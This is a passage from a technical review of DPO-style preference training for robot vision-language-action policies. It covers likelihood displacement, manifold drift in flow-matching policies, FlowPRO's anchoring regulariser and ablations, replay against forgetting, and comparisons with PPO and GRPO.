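*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) proved a general version of this for a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, trained on pairs that have no responses in common. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero and those of the chosen responses stay above zero, even slightly. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on responses that appear in none of the training pairs. Such a policy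 is optimal whatever the value of $\beta$, which only affects how fast training could approach it. The simplified setting is not far from practice, since preference data often has one label per pair and the models have billions of weights.

The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but training may never reach the bad ones. A policy gives each action a score, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the three scores are independent, each DPO step raises the handle's score, lowers the rim's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Starting from the reference above, the ratio reaches ten when the probabilities are about 0.66 for the handle, 0.07 for the rim and 0.28 for the third action. This is close to policy A, so training would need some further effect to end up near policy B.

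### How a rejected action pulls the chosen one down

In a neural network the scores are not independent, because all actions share the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what this does in a single training step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. DPO moves the weights by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where the positive number $C$ combines the step size, $\beta$ and the weight on the pair. To a first approximation,

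$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows or stays the same. But the chosen action loses probability whenever $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. For example, if the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the chosen log-probability falls by $0.2C$ and the rejected one by $2.8C$.

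If the chosen gradient is larger than the rejected one, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities can both rise instead of falling. When Yuan and colleagues trained language models to summarise, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same condition for plain probabilities. They also state that the chosen probability can never fall by more than the rejected one, which is wrong because the guarantee holds only for log-probabilities. With the gradients above, if the chosen probability is 0.9 and the rejected probability is 0.01, their update formula lowers the chosen probability by $0.18C$ and the rejected one by $0.028C$.

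A small invented example shows how sharing can lead to policy B. Many networks score an action by taking the inner product of a hidden vector, which summarises the situation, and the action's own vector. In this example, the action vectors are $(1,0)$ for the handle, $(1,-1)$ for the rim and $(-1,1)$ for pulling back. If training adjusts only the hidden vector, that vector moves along the chosen action's vector minus the rejected one's, which is $(1,0)-(1,-1)=(0,1)$. This lowers the rim's score, leaves the handle's unchanged and raises the score for pulling back. Starting from the same reference, the ratio reaches ten when the probabilities are 0.07 for the handle, 0.01 for the rim and 0.92 for pulling back.

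The numbers in the cup example are made up, but the mechanism is real. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that chosen replies lost probability under DPO when the two replies in a pair differed by only a few edits. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it on a single prompt with one-word answers. They trained the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. Their theory gives the rule used in the cup example, that an answer gains most when its vector aligns with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. That difference can point towards an answer with the opposite meaning.

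For longer replies, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. They add up the hidden vectors over all tokens of each reply, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute

$$H_w\!\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

which has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen replies lost, and subsets with low scores made them more probable. The number of edits between replies, which Pal and colleagues had suspected, did not predict the loss.

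In high-scoring pairs, the rejected reply was often longer than the preferred one. Failed robot runs also tend to be longer than successful ones, so TPO pairs may have the same problem. Length also affects the summed loss directly.

Displacement can give training the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For most prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so making one refusal less likely made refusals in general less likely. A robot trained to prefer one of two slightly different grasps of the same cup could similarly become less likely to grasp it at all.

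Where the two answers differ also matters. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs that differ in one token and are identical afterwards, assuming that the shared tokens are more probable after the chosen token than after the rejected one. In their analysis, training makes the chosen token more probable but the shared tokens after it less probable. In a test on GPT-2 small, chosen answers became more probable when they were a single token and less probable when both answers ended in the same words, with a larger fall for longer endings. OpenVLA's seven-token actions could show the same pattern if two actions differ in an early coordinate and agree on the later ones. However, in the runs with shared endings, the chosen answers lost probability even though the measured gradients did not meet the theory's condition for a fall, perhaps because its one-step approximation was too rough.

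### Rejected actions that were already unlikely

Training lowers the probability of a rejected action even if the policy would hardly ever take it. This frees almost no probability, but it still changes the relative probabilities of the other actions. Ren and Sutherland (2024) called this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

Suppose that, in a state reached only by the failed run in a TPO pair, the policy's usual action has probability 0.80, a good recovery has 0.15, the rejected action has 0.001, and a fourth action has the rest. If each action's score can change independently, a gradient step of size 1 against the rejected action lowers its score by almost 1 and raises every other score by that action's own probability. The usual action's score therefore rises the most, so its probability increases to 0.89 while the recovery's falls to 0.087, although neither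 was labelled. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, finds more generally that the less likely the rejected item is, the more strongly probability concentrates on the top output.

When the chosen and rejected actions belong to the same state and have independent scores, the part of the DPO update that favours the chosen action exactly cancels this side effect. This cancellation does not happen in a state that only one of the two trajectories visits.

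*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the harm to an imbalance in the loss's derivatives. The derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the derivative for the chosen response fades. This overstates the imbalance, because training changes scores, and changing the score of a very unlikely action barely moves its probability. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives stay equal in size. The paper's toy experiment, which trained a small network on four prompts and ten responses, is better evidence. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it to responses that appeared in no pair. The problem was milder when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12 than when rejected responses started at 0.02.

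*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) provides more direct evidence. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, DPO widened the margin by 14.5 log units, but the log-probability of chosen replies fell by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of unrelated replies fell by 27.6, while that of the model's most probable output rose. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the downward push on rejected replies that were already improbable, chosen replies instead gained about 1.2 log units, and the margin still grew by more than 8. Their change also made the loss flatten out later, so training kept pushing chosen replies up for longer. The weaker push on rejected replies may therefore not explain the whole difference.

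Some robot data may have this problem, such as the noise-based rejected actions in Xia and colleagues' DPO baseline. Rejected actions taken from the policy's own rollouts are less likely to have it.

Researchers disagree about where the lost probability goes. In Jian and colleagues' theorem, it goes mainly to the output that was already most probable. Their experiment on the question "11 × 12 = ?" gives weaker support for this, because the answer that was initially most probable gained probability without being a preferred answer, but the preferred answers gained too. In Razin and colleagues' theory, where the probability goes depends on the direction of the action vectors, so it can go to an output that was not the most probable.

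A robot policy that puts more probability on its usual action becomes more predictable, much as it would with a lower decoding temperature, and could succeed more often. A shift towards whatever least resembles the rejected action is more dangerous.

Of the models studied in this literature, vision-language models are the most similar to VLAs. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the implicit reward of chosen answers declined when they trained such models with standard DPO. They argue that the models then rely on common word patterns instead of the image. A robot policy with this fault would repeat habitual movements whatever the camera showed. The fault is not inevitable, since VISTA's swapped pairs increased dependence on the image. Displacement also remains unsolved for language models, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists it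 as a critical issue.

### Continuous actions and manifold drift

With action tokens, probability taken from one bin must go to other bins, and every bin represents a movement within the range of the training data. A flow-matching policy has no fixed set of bins. Its preference loss uses prediction errors, which have a minimum of zero but no upper limit.

In the earlier example, where the reference had an error of 2.0 on each chunk, predicting the chosen chunk perfectly would add only $2.0\beta$ to the margin. The margin can grow further only if the error on the rejected chunk increases.

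The problem is clearest at the start of denoising. If the chosen and rejected chunks share the same noise, the network receives nearly the same input for both and has to predict nearly the same velocity. Take a single coordinate in which the target velocity is 1 for the chosen chunk and 0 for the rejected one. The chosen error minus the rejected error is then

$$(v-1)^2-v^2=1-2v.$$

The squares cancel, so the difference keeps falling as $v$ grows. A prediction of 1 would be right, but 2 gives a lower loss and 10 an even lower one. If the better grasp lies a centimetre to the right of the bad one, moving further right still lowers the loss after the gripper has reached the better grasp. The logistic function in DPO weakens this push as the margin grows but never reverses it.

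*Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Kai and colleagues, 2025) reports a related conflict in video generation. When a model barely distinguished the two videos in a pair, its updates for them were nearly identical, so making one less likely also made the other less likely.

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied manifold drift, which occurs when a tuned model produces outputs that the reference model cannot. The manifold is the set of outputs the reference model can produce, pictured as a smooth surface inside a larger space. For a robot, the larger space would contain every possible list of numbers in an action chunk, and the surface would contain only the coordinated movements the reference policy makes. The ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective cannot leave this surface, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so any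 output with zero probability stays at zero.

Their theorem gives a condition under which one training step causes drift. Let $F(\theta,\epsilon)$ be the output that weights $\theta$ produce from noise $\epsilon$, and let $P_\perp$ pick out the part of a movement perpendicular to the surface at the reference's output. If

$$P_\perp\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\Big)\neq0$$

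at the reference weights, every sufficiently small gradient step moves the output off the surface. A point that moves a short distance $\alpha$ along a smooth surface leaves the flat plane touching it by only about $\alpha^2$, whereas a step meeting this condition leaves by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. For small steps the second amount is larger, so the new point cannot lie on the surface.

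The proof does not show that preference training meets the condition, and the theorem applies to any loss, including SFT. The proof also requires a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and an output that varies smoothly with the weights. But a flow with a well-behaved velocity field spreads Gaussian noise over the whole space, so strictly no output is impossible and nothing counts as drift. The idea is useful for real networks only with some tolerance for how far an output may lie from the surface.

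In the toy experiment, Han and colleagues trained a small flow model to produce points on a curved surface in three dimensions, then tuned it to prefer two bumps over a dip. Each model produced 10,000 points after tuning, and a point counted as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value.

| Share of points, per cent | In preferred region | On surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
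| Imitation of preferred points | 93.6 | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Flow DPO, $\beta=1$ | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow DPO, $\beta=10$ | 76.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Flow DPO, $\beta=100$ | 43.4 | 88.2 | 37.7 |

With $\beta=1$, 92 per cent of points had preferred horizontal positions, but none had the right height. A much larger $\beta$ kept points on the surface, but fewer than half reached the bumps. Simply imitating the preferred points worked better than plain preference training at any of these settings. The preference loss did help in Han and colleagues' own method, which adds a term that anchors the model to the preferred points. This method put 87.6 per cent of points both in the preferred region and on the surface.

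The same trade-off appeared in a full-size image generator. After preference training for legible text, its text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, but its score for following the prompt fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

Han and colleagues expect drift to be more dangerous in robotics but did not test this. Drift could explain why DEFLECT collapsed without its SFT term, but a success rate cannot show whether the actions had left the reference model's range. Han and colleagues also accept that a weak model may need to leave that range. A robot that has never grasped a mug correctly, for instance, has to learn a new movement.

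### Small losses over many steps

A robot has to act well many times in a row. If every step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and one failure ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent. At 0.97 per step, the figure is about 22 per cent. A drop of two percentage points per step lowers the success rate for the whole task by nearly 40 points. For comparison, in Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments, the probability of the preferred word fell by at least 21 percentage points in every run.

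The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can retry a failed grasp, and too optimistic if the first slip leads to states where it makes more errors. If the robot always executes the most probable token, a token's probability can also fall without making the step less reliable.

### When a fall in probability is harmless

The preferred action can lose probability without harm if equally good actions gain it. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable increases were in other spellings of the same word. They also point out that DPO has often improved language models, which suggests that much of this displacement is harmless.

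Robotics leaves even more room for harmless displacement, because neighbouring action tokens can differ by a fifth of a millimetre and a cup can be grasped in many ways. In GRAPE, the chosen trajectory may be the best of five failures, so a policy that makes it less likely could be improving.

For token-based policies, one check is to add up the probability of all bins close to the demonstrated movement. Suppose tuning lowers the probability of the demonstrated bin from 0.60 to 0.20, but the total for the eleven bins within a millimetre of it stays at 0.95. The robot then moves almost as it did before tuning. If the total has fallen too, the policy may now favour another good grasp or may no longer reach for the cup, and the probabilities alone are not enough to tell which.

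To find out, researchers can put both policies in the same simulated states, draw many actions from each, and continue the task from the actions that became more common. This test needs only samples, so it also works for flow-matching policies. In the cup example, if the arm usually returns and takes the handle after pulling back, policy B is only slower.

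## What keeps a tuned policy near its demonstrations

DPO compares the chosen and rejected actions with each other, so its reference policy does little to stop both from becoming less likely. Roboticists therefore add anchor terms to the training objective to keep the tuned policy near the reference policy or the demonstrations. The most informative test of such terms comes from *FlowPRO*, a method for flow-matching policies that Wu, Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026. They added two anchors to the DPO loss and used a real robot to measure the effect of removing each one.

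### Rolling back to make a pair

An operator watches a two-armed robot attempt a task and triggers a rollback when a mistake is coming. The robot moves back to a point just before the mistake, and the movement it has undone becomes the rejected trajectory. A headset shows the camera image from that earlier moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then steers the arms through the correct movement, which becomes the chosen trajectory.

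Both trajectories start from nearly the same state, as DPO requires, although resetting a scene by eye is only approximate. Resetting was also the part of the system that operators liked least. In a small survey, operators agreed that resetting was quick in about 56 per cent of responses, compared with roughly 80 per cent or more for the other questions.

The method needs few corrections. For a packing task, Wu and colleagues used 773 demonstrations for SFT, then collected 40, 30 and 30 pairs over three rounds of preference training.

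The two trajectories share only their first state, but the loss requires a chosen and a rejected chunk for every state. For a state on the rejected trajectory, the rejected chunk is the robot's next 50 recorded steps, which last one second. To make the chosen chunk, a program finds the nearest point on the corrected trajectory by comparing position, orientation and gripper opening. The chunk's first 35 steps follow a smooth curve that joins the corrected trajectory further along, and the last 15 follow that trajectory.

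No person demonstrated these bridging movements, so some could be unsafe. Wu and colleagues do not start bridges in the last second of a failed segment, when the arm may be about to hit something. They concede that a bridge starting beside an obstacle could still pass through it, but argue that the tuned policy would turn back before getting that close. They saw no failures caused by bridges in their tests.

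States on the corrected trajectory and in the original demonstrations have no rejected chunk, so the method uses the recorded chunk as both chosen and rejected.

### A loss with two anchors

The loss uses the same error-based implicit reward as other preference losses for flow-matching policies, here with a factor of $\beta/2$:

$$r(A)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(A)-\ell_\theta(A)\big).$$

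Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the rewards of the chosen and rejected chunks, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac13\Big[-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+R(r_w)+R(r_l)\Big]+\ell_\theta(A_w),\qquad R(r)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, also called the contrastive term. The last is the SFT loss on the chosen chunk. The proximal regulariser $R$ comes between them. It is smallest at $r=0$ and grows by about half a unit for each unit the reward moves away from zero in either direction.

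If the chosen reward is −100 and the rejected reward is −110, the DPO term is about 0.00005, close to its ideal value of zero, but the two regularisers add up to 105. If the two rewards could vary freely, the contrastive and proximal terms would balance at a chosen reward of about 0.76 and a rejected reward of about −0.76, whereas plain DPO has no such balance point.

The regulariser comes from work on language models. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into two parts whose combined gradient equals that of the original loss. One part raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often people prefer it. The other penalises differences between the implicit rewards of any two responses, whatever their labels. If this penalty covered every possible pair of responses, it would reach its minimum only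 when the policy matched the reference. Standard DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so the rewards of both responses in a pair can fall together without increasing the penalty.

Guo and colleagues group all the unlabelled responses into a single "hyper-response", since nobody can enumerate every response. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Comparing each labelled response with the hyper-response fixes its absolute probability as well as its ratio to the others.

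In a continuous action space, the two labelled chunks each have zero probability, so the remainder has probability 1 under both the tuned and reference policies, and its implicit reward is zero. *FlowPRO* therefore compares each labelled chunk's reward with zero. This comparison separates the two policies in the earlier cup example, which had the same DPO loss. With $\beta=1$, $R(r_w)+R(r_l)$ is 1.7 for policy A, which usually reaches for the handle, and 2.6 for policy B, which usually pulls back.

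The regulariser is still weaker for continuous action chunks than for discrete responses. When labelled discrete responses lose probability, the unlabelled ones gain it. The total probability of unlabelled continuous chunks stays at 1 however much the policy changes, so the regulariser constrains the policy only by limiting its error on labelled chunks.

### Why identical pairs leave only the anchors

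When the chosen and rejected chunks are the same, $r_w-r_l$ is always zero. The contrastive term equals $\log 2$ whatever the policy does, so it has no gradient. The SFT term and the regulariser remain. With the published settings ($\beta=3.5$ and the weights above), their combined gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L=\Big[1-0.58\,\big(2\sigma(r)-1\big)\Big]\nabla\ell_\theta(A).$$

The bracket always lies between 0.42 and 1.58, so on a demonstration the method is SFT with an adjustable step size. The policy learns more slowly from chunks it already predicts better than the reference did, and faster from chunks it predicts worse. This lets Wu and colleagues mix preference pairs, corrections and demonstrations in the same batch under one loss.

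### Removing the anchors one at a time

The packing task requires each arm to insert a cosmetics container into a slot in a holder, to within a centimetre. Wu and colleagues trained the policy for one round with each version of the loss. They then ran 100 trials from familiar starting positions and 100 with the containers in areas the SFT data never covered.

| Success rate, per cent | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
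|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 94 | 91 |
| Without the SFT term | 88 | 81 |
| SFT term alone | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and SFT, no regulariser | 87 | 70 |
| Plain DPO | 13 | 5 |

Plain DPO collapsed, possibly in part because of its data. Pairs with identical chosen and rejected chunks give it no gradient, so the corrections and demonstrations effectively drop out of training. If all versions used the same data, as the paper's formulas indicate, plain DPO learned only from states on 40 failed segments. Adding the SFT term keeps the policy near the chosen chunks, but it also lets the policy learn from the corrections and demonstrations again, and the ablation does not separate these two effects.

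DPO with the SFT term did no better than SFT alone. Learning from failures helped only when the regulariser was also included. This full loss beat SFT by 16 points in unfamiliar positions (about three standard errors), but by only 4 points in familiar ones (about one). Removing the SFT term from the full loss lowered performance in unfamiliar positions by 10 points (about two standard errors).

Under plain DPO, the policy became worse at predicting the chosen chunks, which were the corrections it was supposed to learn. Their implicit reward fell to about −100 during training, although the margin over the rejected chunks stayed positive. With $\beta=3.5$, that means the prediction error on the chosen chunks rose by about 57. A two-armed chunk contains 1,000 numbers, so the rise is about 0.06 per number if the code sums the errors, as the formula does, and far larger if it averages them. Because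 the error is only a surrogate, the rise does not give an exact fall in probability.

Adding the SFT term kept the chosen reward high, but the rejected reward continued to fall without limit, which monitoring only the chosen chunks would have missed. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the runaway error on the rejected chunks. That is plausible, because the same network weights produce both chunks from the same state. But the regulariser also changes how strongly training pulls the policy toward the chosen chunks, so its benefit doesn't prove that the error on the rejected chunks was the cause.

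### Results on four tasks

After three rounds of training, Wu and colleagues compared the full method with four alternatives. The other tasks were fitting a cap on a pen in mid-air, plugging a USB lamp into a power strip, and opening, filling and closing a pencil case. The table gives the results with π0.5 as the base policy.

| Success rate, per cent | Packing | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
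| DAgger | 86 | 86 | 82 | 85 |
| DAgger with FlowPRO's batch mix | 93 | 92 | 89 | 87 |
| Advantage conditioning | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| TPO | 95 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| *FlowPRO* | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 |

Advantage conditioning, the method used in π\*0.6, trains the policy with an extra input that marks behaviour as good or bad, then sets that input to "good" when the robot runs. With π0 as the base policy, FlowPRO scored 99, 98, 92 and 93 per cent, again the best on every task. Across the two base policies, it led TPO by 3 to 7 points.

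Much of the advantage over DAgger came from changing the mix of data in each training batch. In ordinary DAgger, new corrections form only a small share of the training data. Making them most of each batch, without a preference loss, raised the success rate averaged across both base policies from 84.1 to 89.3 per cent, compared with 96.0 per cent for the full method.

The TPO baseline was stronger than the original TPO from GRAPE. Wu and colleagues gave it the same regulariser as their own method and an SFT term on the chosen trajectory, and changed only the reward, which they summed over the whole trajectory. Its good results therefore do not show that unanchored TPO is safe. They also do not isolate the effect of comparing single states, because memory limits restricted TPO to training on only some of the states in each trajectory.

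The paper is less clear about its sample sizes. The main text describes 100 trials for each of three training runs, but the statistical appendix gives 100 per table entry. Even with the smaller count, the lead over each alternative is very unlikely to be chance when the results are pooled across all eight combinations of task and base policy. The paper shows the starting policy's success rate only in a plot, so the gain over that policy can't be calculated exactly.

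### Why plain DPO collapsed here but not in CrossVLA

In CrossVLA, Liu also trained a flow-matching policy with plain DPO, and the success rate did not change. The set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | FlowPRO's plain DPO | CrossVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 25,000 | 500 |
| Examples per step | 20 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Adapters | None mentioned | LoRA, rank 32 |
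| Factor on the error difference | 1.75 | 0.1 |
| Rejected actions | The robot's real failures | Policy samples with added noise |
| Test bed | Real robot | Simulation |

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses. Training length seems to be the strongest explanation. FlowPRO's policy processed 500,000 examples in a round, while Liu's processed only 500. Liu's higher learning rate partly offsets this difference, but the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which roughly indicates how far the weights can move, is still about five times larger in FlowPRO. CrossVLA may have stopped training before any collapse could begin.

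The adapters may have helped too. LoRA can change each weight matrix in only a small number of directions, which leaves less room for the error to grow. *FlowPRO* does not mention adapters, so training may have updated all of its policy's weights.

The type of rejected action could also affect how far the policy drifts from its demonstrations. Random noise points in a different direction in every pair, so the pushes away from it may largely cancel. Real failures tend to repeat, as when a container keeps hitting the same rim, so the pushes away from them add up.

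LIBERO could have hidden some damage to CrossVLA's policy, since a policy that misses by a few millimetres may still pass a LIBERO task but will fail to fit a container into a tight slot. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DEFLECT's policy collapsed in simulation when Zhu and colleagues removed its SFT term. The factor multiplying the error difference is an unlikely cause, unless the two programs scale the error differently. CrossVLA uses a smaller factor, which lets the policy move further before the DPO loss flattens and should have made it less stable than DEFLECT's.

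An easy test would be to continue Liu's training for 25,000 steps and measure the error on held-out demonstrations along the way. If the error rises steadily, training length is the main difference.

### What each anchor holds in place

The reference policy in the DPO loss only weakly constrains the tuned policy, as the fall to −100 shows. FlowPRO also replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round, so over several rounds the reference moves with the policy. Some developers leave the reference out. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a VLA tuned with SimPO, a loss that compares average log-probabilities per token without a reference, and reports that SimPO performed about as well as DPO while using less memory.

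In *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit penalty for departing from the reference, alongside other anchors, in imitation training. They trained π0 on a single LIBERO task and then retested it on 20 other tasks.

| Success rate, per cent | New task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 49 |
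| Plain SFT | 90 | 9 |
| SFT with a penalty on velocity changes | 80 | 5 |
| SFT with replay | 90 | 18 |
| SFT with LoRA | 90 | 24 |
| Conservative SFT | 90 | 34 |

The penalty, a stand-in for a KL divergence, is the squared difference between the velocities that the tuned and frozen policies predict. It did not protect the other tasks. One likely reason is that it applies only to images from the new task, so the two policies can agree on those images and still differ on others. Its weight was also fixed at 0.01, and a larger weight might have worked better.

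The **SFT term** acts directly on displacement because it raises the chosen action's likelihood regardless of the margin. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses it in language agents, where it stops the expert's action from losing probability while the preference loss suppresses a bad one. The term does not constrain rejected actions.

SFT alone can also cause drift. In a real-robot test, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues taught π0.5 to move tall test tubes. Afterwards, it could still find the objects it used to grasp, but it closed the gripper too high above them.

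In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in policies trained on 80 to 100 demonstrations of one task. A policy that had learned to put bread on a plate tended to keep reaching for the bread when told to pick up an apple. When changes to the visual encoder's weights were penalised, the policy followed instructions about new objects in 50 of 60 trials, compared with 18 when it had no penalty but a second technique steered it towards the new instruction as it ran. The penalty alone did not help with instructions about new positions, such as taking the left cup instead of the right one, and the policy failed all 60 of those trials.

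*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) anchors the backbone's internal vectors instead of its weights. A frozen copy of the vision-language model processes the same images and text, and the loss penalises differences between the copy's vectors and the backbone's at every layer.

Unlike the SFT term, the **proximal regulariser** constrains the policy on rejected examples as well as chosen ones. Strengthening it can also help where raising $\beta$ does not. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of the desirable examples from a language-model dataset, the tuned model won only 5.6 per cent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred replies. Raising $\beta$ as much as a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but making the regulariser seven times stronger raised the win rate to 57.2 per cent. The evidence for robots comes from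 one ablation on one task.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change but does not control which skills the change affects. In Zhang, Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the success rate of π0 with rank-16 adapters fell only from 40 to 38 per cent on LIBERO's goal suite, but from 58 to 10 per cent on the object suite.

Conservative SFT, the proposed method, did best on the retained tasks. It gives each demonstration a weight that shrinks exponentially as the policy's current error on it grows, so the least familiar examples cannot change the network much early in training. This weighting also slows learning when a new task requires new movements.

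### Replay and forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports how much replay VLAs need when they learn ten LIBERO tasks in sequence by imitation.

With 1,000 stored steps per earlier task, about 20 per cent of the data, π0's success on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.6 points as it learned new ones, while GR00T N1.5 lost 2.7 points and small policies without pretraining lost between 13 and 25. With only 2 per cent of the data, the two VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50. A buffer of 0.2 per cent was too small for any of them.

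Resistance to forgetting depends on replay. Without it, π0 lost 70 points on the object suite. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks only reduced the drop to 61 points, whereas replay with the larger buffer eliminated it. Some of the apparent forgetting was shallow, though, since a few training steps on an old task restored performance on it.

These results seem to conflict with the table above, where the policy lost 31 points on its other tasks even though replay made up half of every batch. The contents of the buffers may explain the difference. The sequential experiments replayed data from exactly the tasks they later tested, whereas Zhang, Zhai and colleagues sampled uniformly from the pretraining data and may have drawn too few examples of each tested task.

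Both sets of results come from imitation training, where every example pulls the policy towards a recorded action. A preference loss also pushes it away from rejected actions, so the same amount of replay may protect the policy less. *FlowPRO* fills 20 per cent of each batch with demonstrations in the first round. In later rounds, it uses 15 per cent demonstrations and 15 per cent older preference data. Wu and colleagues did not vary these shares, and they tested each policy only on the task it was tuned for. HAPO, which kept its success on its original tasks, filled half of each batch with demonstrations.

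## Preference losses compared with online reinforcement learning and other alternatives

FlowPRO did better than DAgger and advantage conditioning, but all three learn from behaviour recorded before each round of training. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps acting while it learns, so its newest mistakes become training data. Online reinforcement learning is now routine for VLAs in simulation, though it looked impractical in 2024, and several groups have compared it with DPO.

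### PPO, GRPO and DPO on the same policy

PPO raises the probability of actions that turn out better than a critic expected, and limits how far one update can change that probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It runs the policy several times from the same start and scores each run's reward $R_i$ against the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

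If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and two runs out of eight succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu and colleagues tuned OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place with PPO, GRPO and a trajectory-wise form of DPO, and found that PPO worked best. All three methods trained the same adapters, with two random seeds each, and used sparse rewards that the robot earned only by completing a stage of the task.

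Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for DPO's weakness. The first is that sparse rewards barely distinguish trajectories. If the only stages are grasping and placing, for example, every run gets one of three scores, and two runs that never touch the object tie even if one came within a centimetre of it. The second is that offline data differs from live execution, because the preference pairs show states that an earlier policy visited.

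The first explanation also limits what Liu and colleagues' comparison shows, because they left out GRAPE's scoring, which can distinguish between two failures and produced much of GRAPE's gain. Their result is good evidence that PPO makes better use of a sparse reward than DPO does, but it doesn't show that PPO would beat DPO with well-chosen pairs.

They also found that, under changed conditions, reinforcement learning did substantially better than SFT when the change affected execution and moderately better when it affected the meaning of the task, but only matched SFT when the change was visual. This pattern makes sense if the main benefit of reinforcement learning is practice in the states the policy reaches by itself.

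Later results support PPO over GRPO. The paper on RLinf, a software framework for training VLAs with reinforcement learning, reports that PPO consistently did better than GRPO and was more stable on 25 simulated pick-and-place tasks. On the same tasks, *D-VLA* (2026) reports training success of 86.3 per cent for π0.5 with PPO and 78.7 per cent with GRPO. PPO also led in two other frameworks, by about 15 and 16 points. GRPO ran about 1.7 times as fast, so a comparison at equal time might be closer. Neither source tested DPO, which has sometimes beaten GRPO in direct comparisons. In CrossVLA, for example, Liu found that GRPO did worse than DPO on one LIBERO suite with the computing power available.

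### When robot runs are scarce

The number of runs each method is allowed probably explains much of this disagreement. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave online GRPO and offline DPO the same number of simulator runs. They also tried GRPO inside a world model, a video generator that predicts the next eight camera frames from the last four frames and a chunk of actions. A separate classifier labels each generated run as a success or failure. The policy was a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of action tokens.

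| Success rate, per cent | 128 runs | 1,280 runs | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (SFT) | 33.6 | 33.6 | 23.7 |
| Online GRPO | 33.2 | 37.1 | 24.7 |
| Offline DPO | 37.3 | 42.4 | 19.5 |
| GRPO in the world model | 47.1 | 57.6 | 29.6 |

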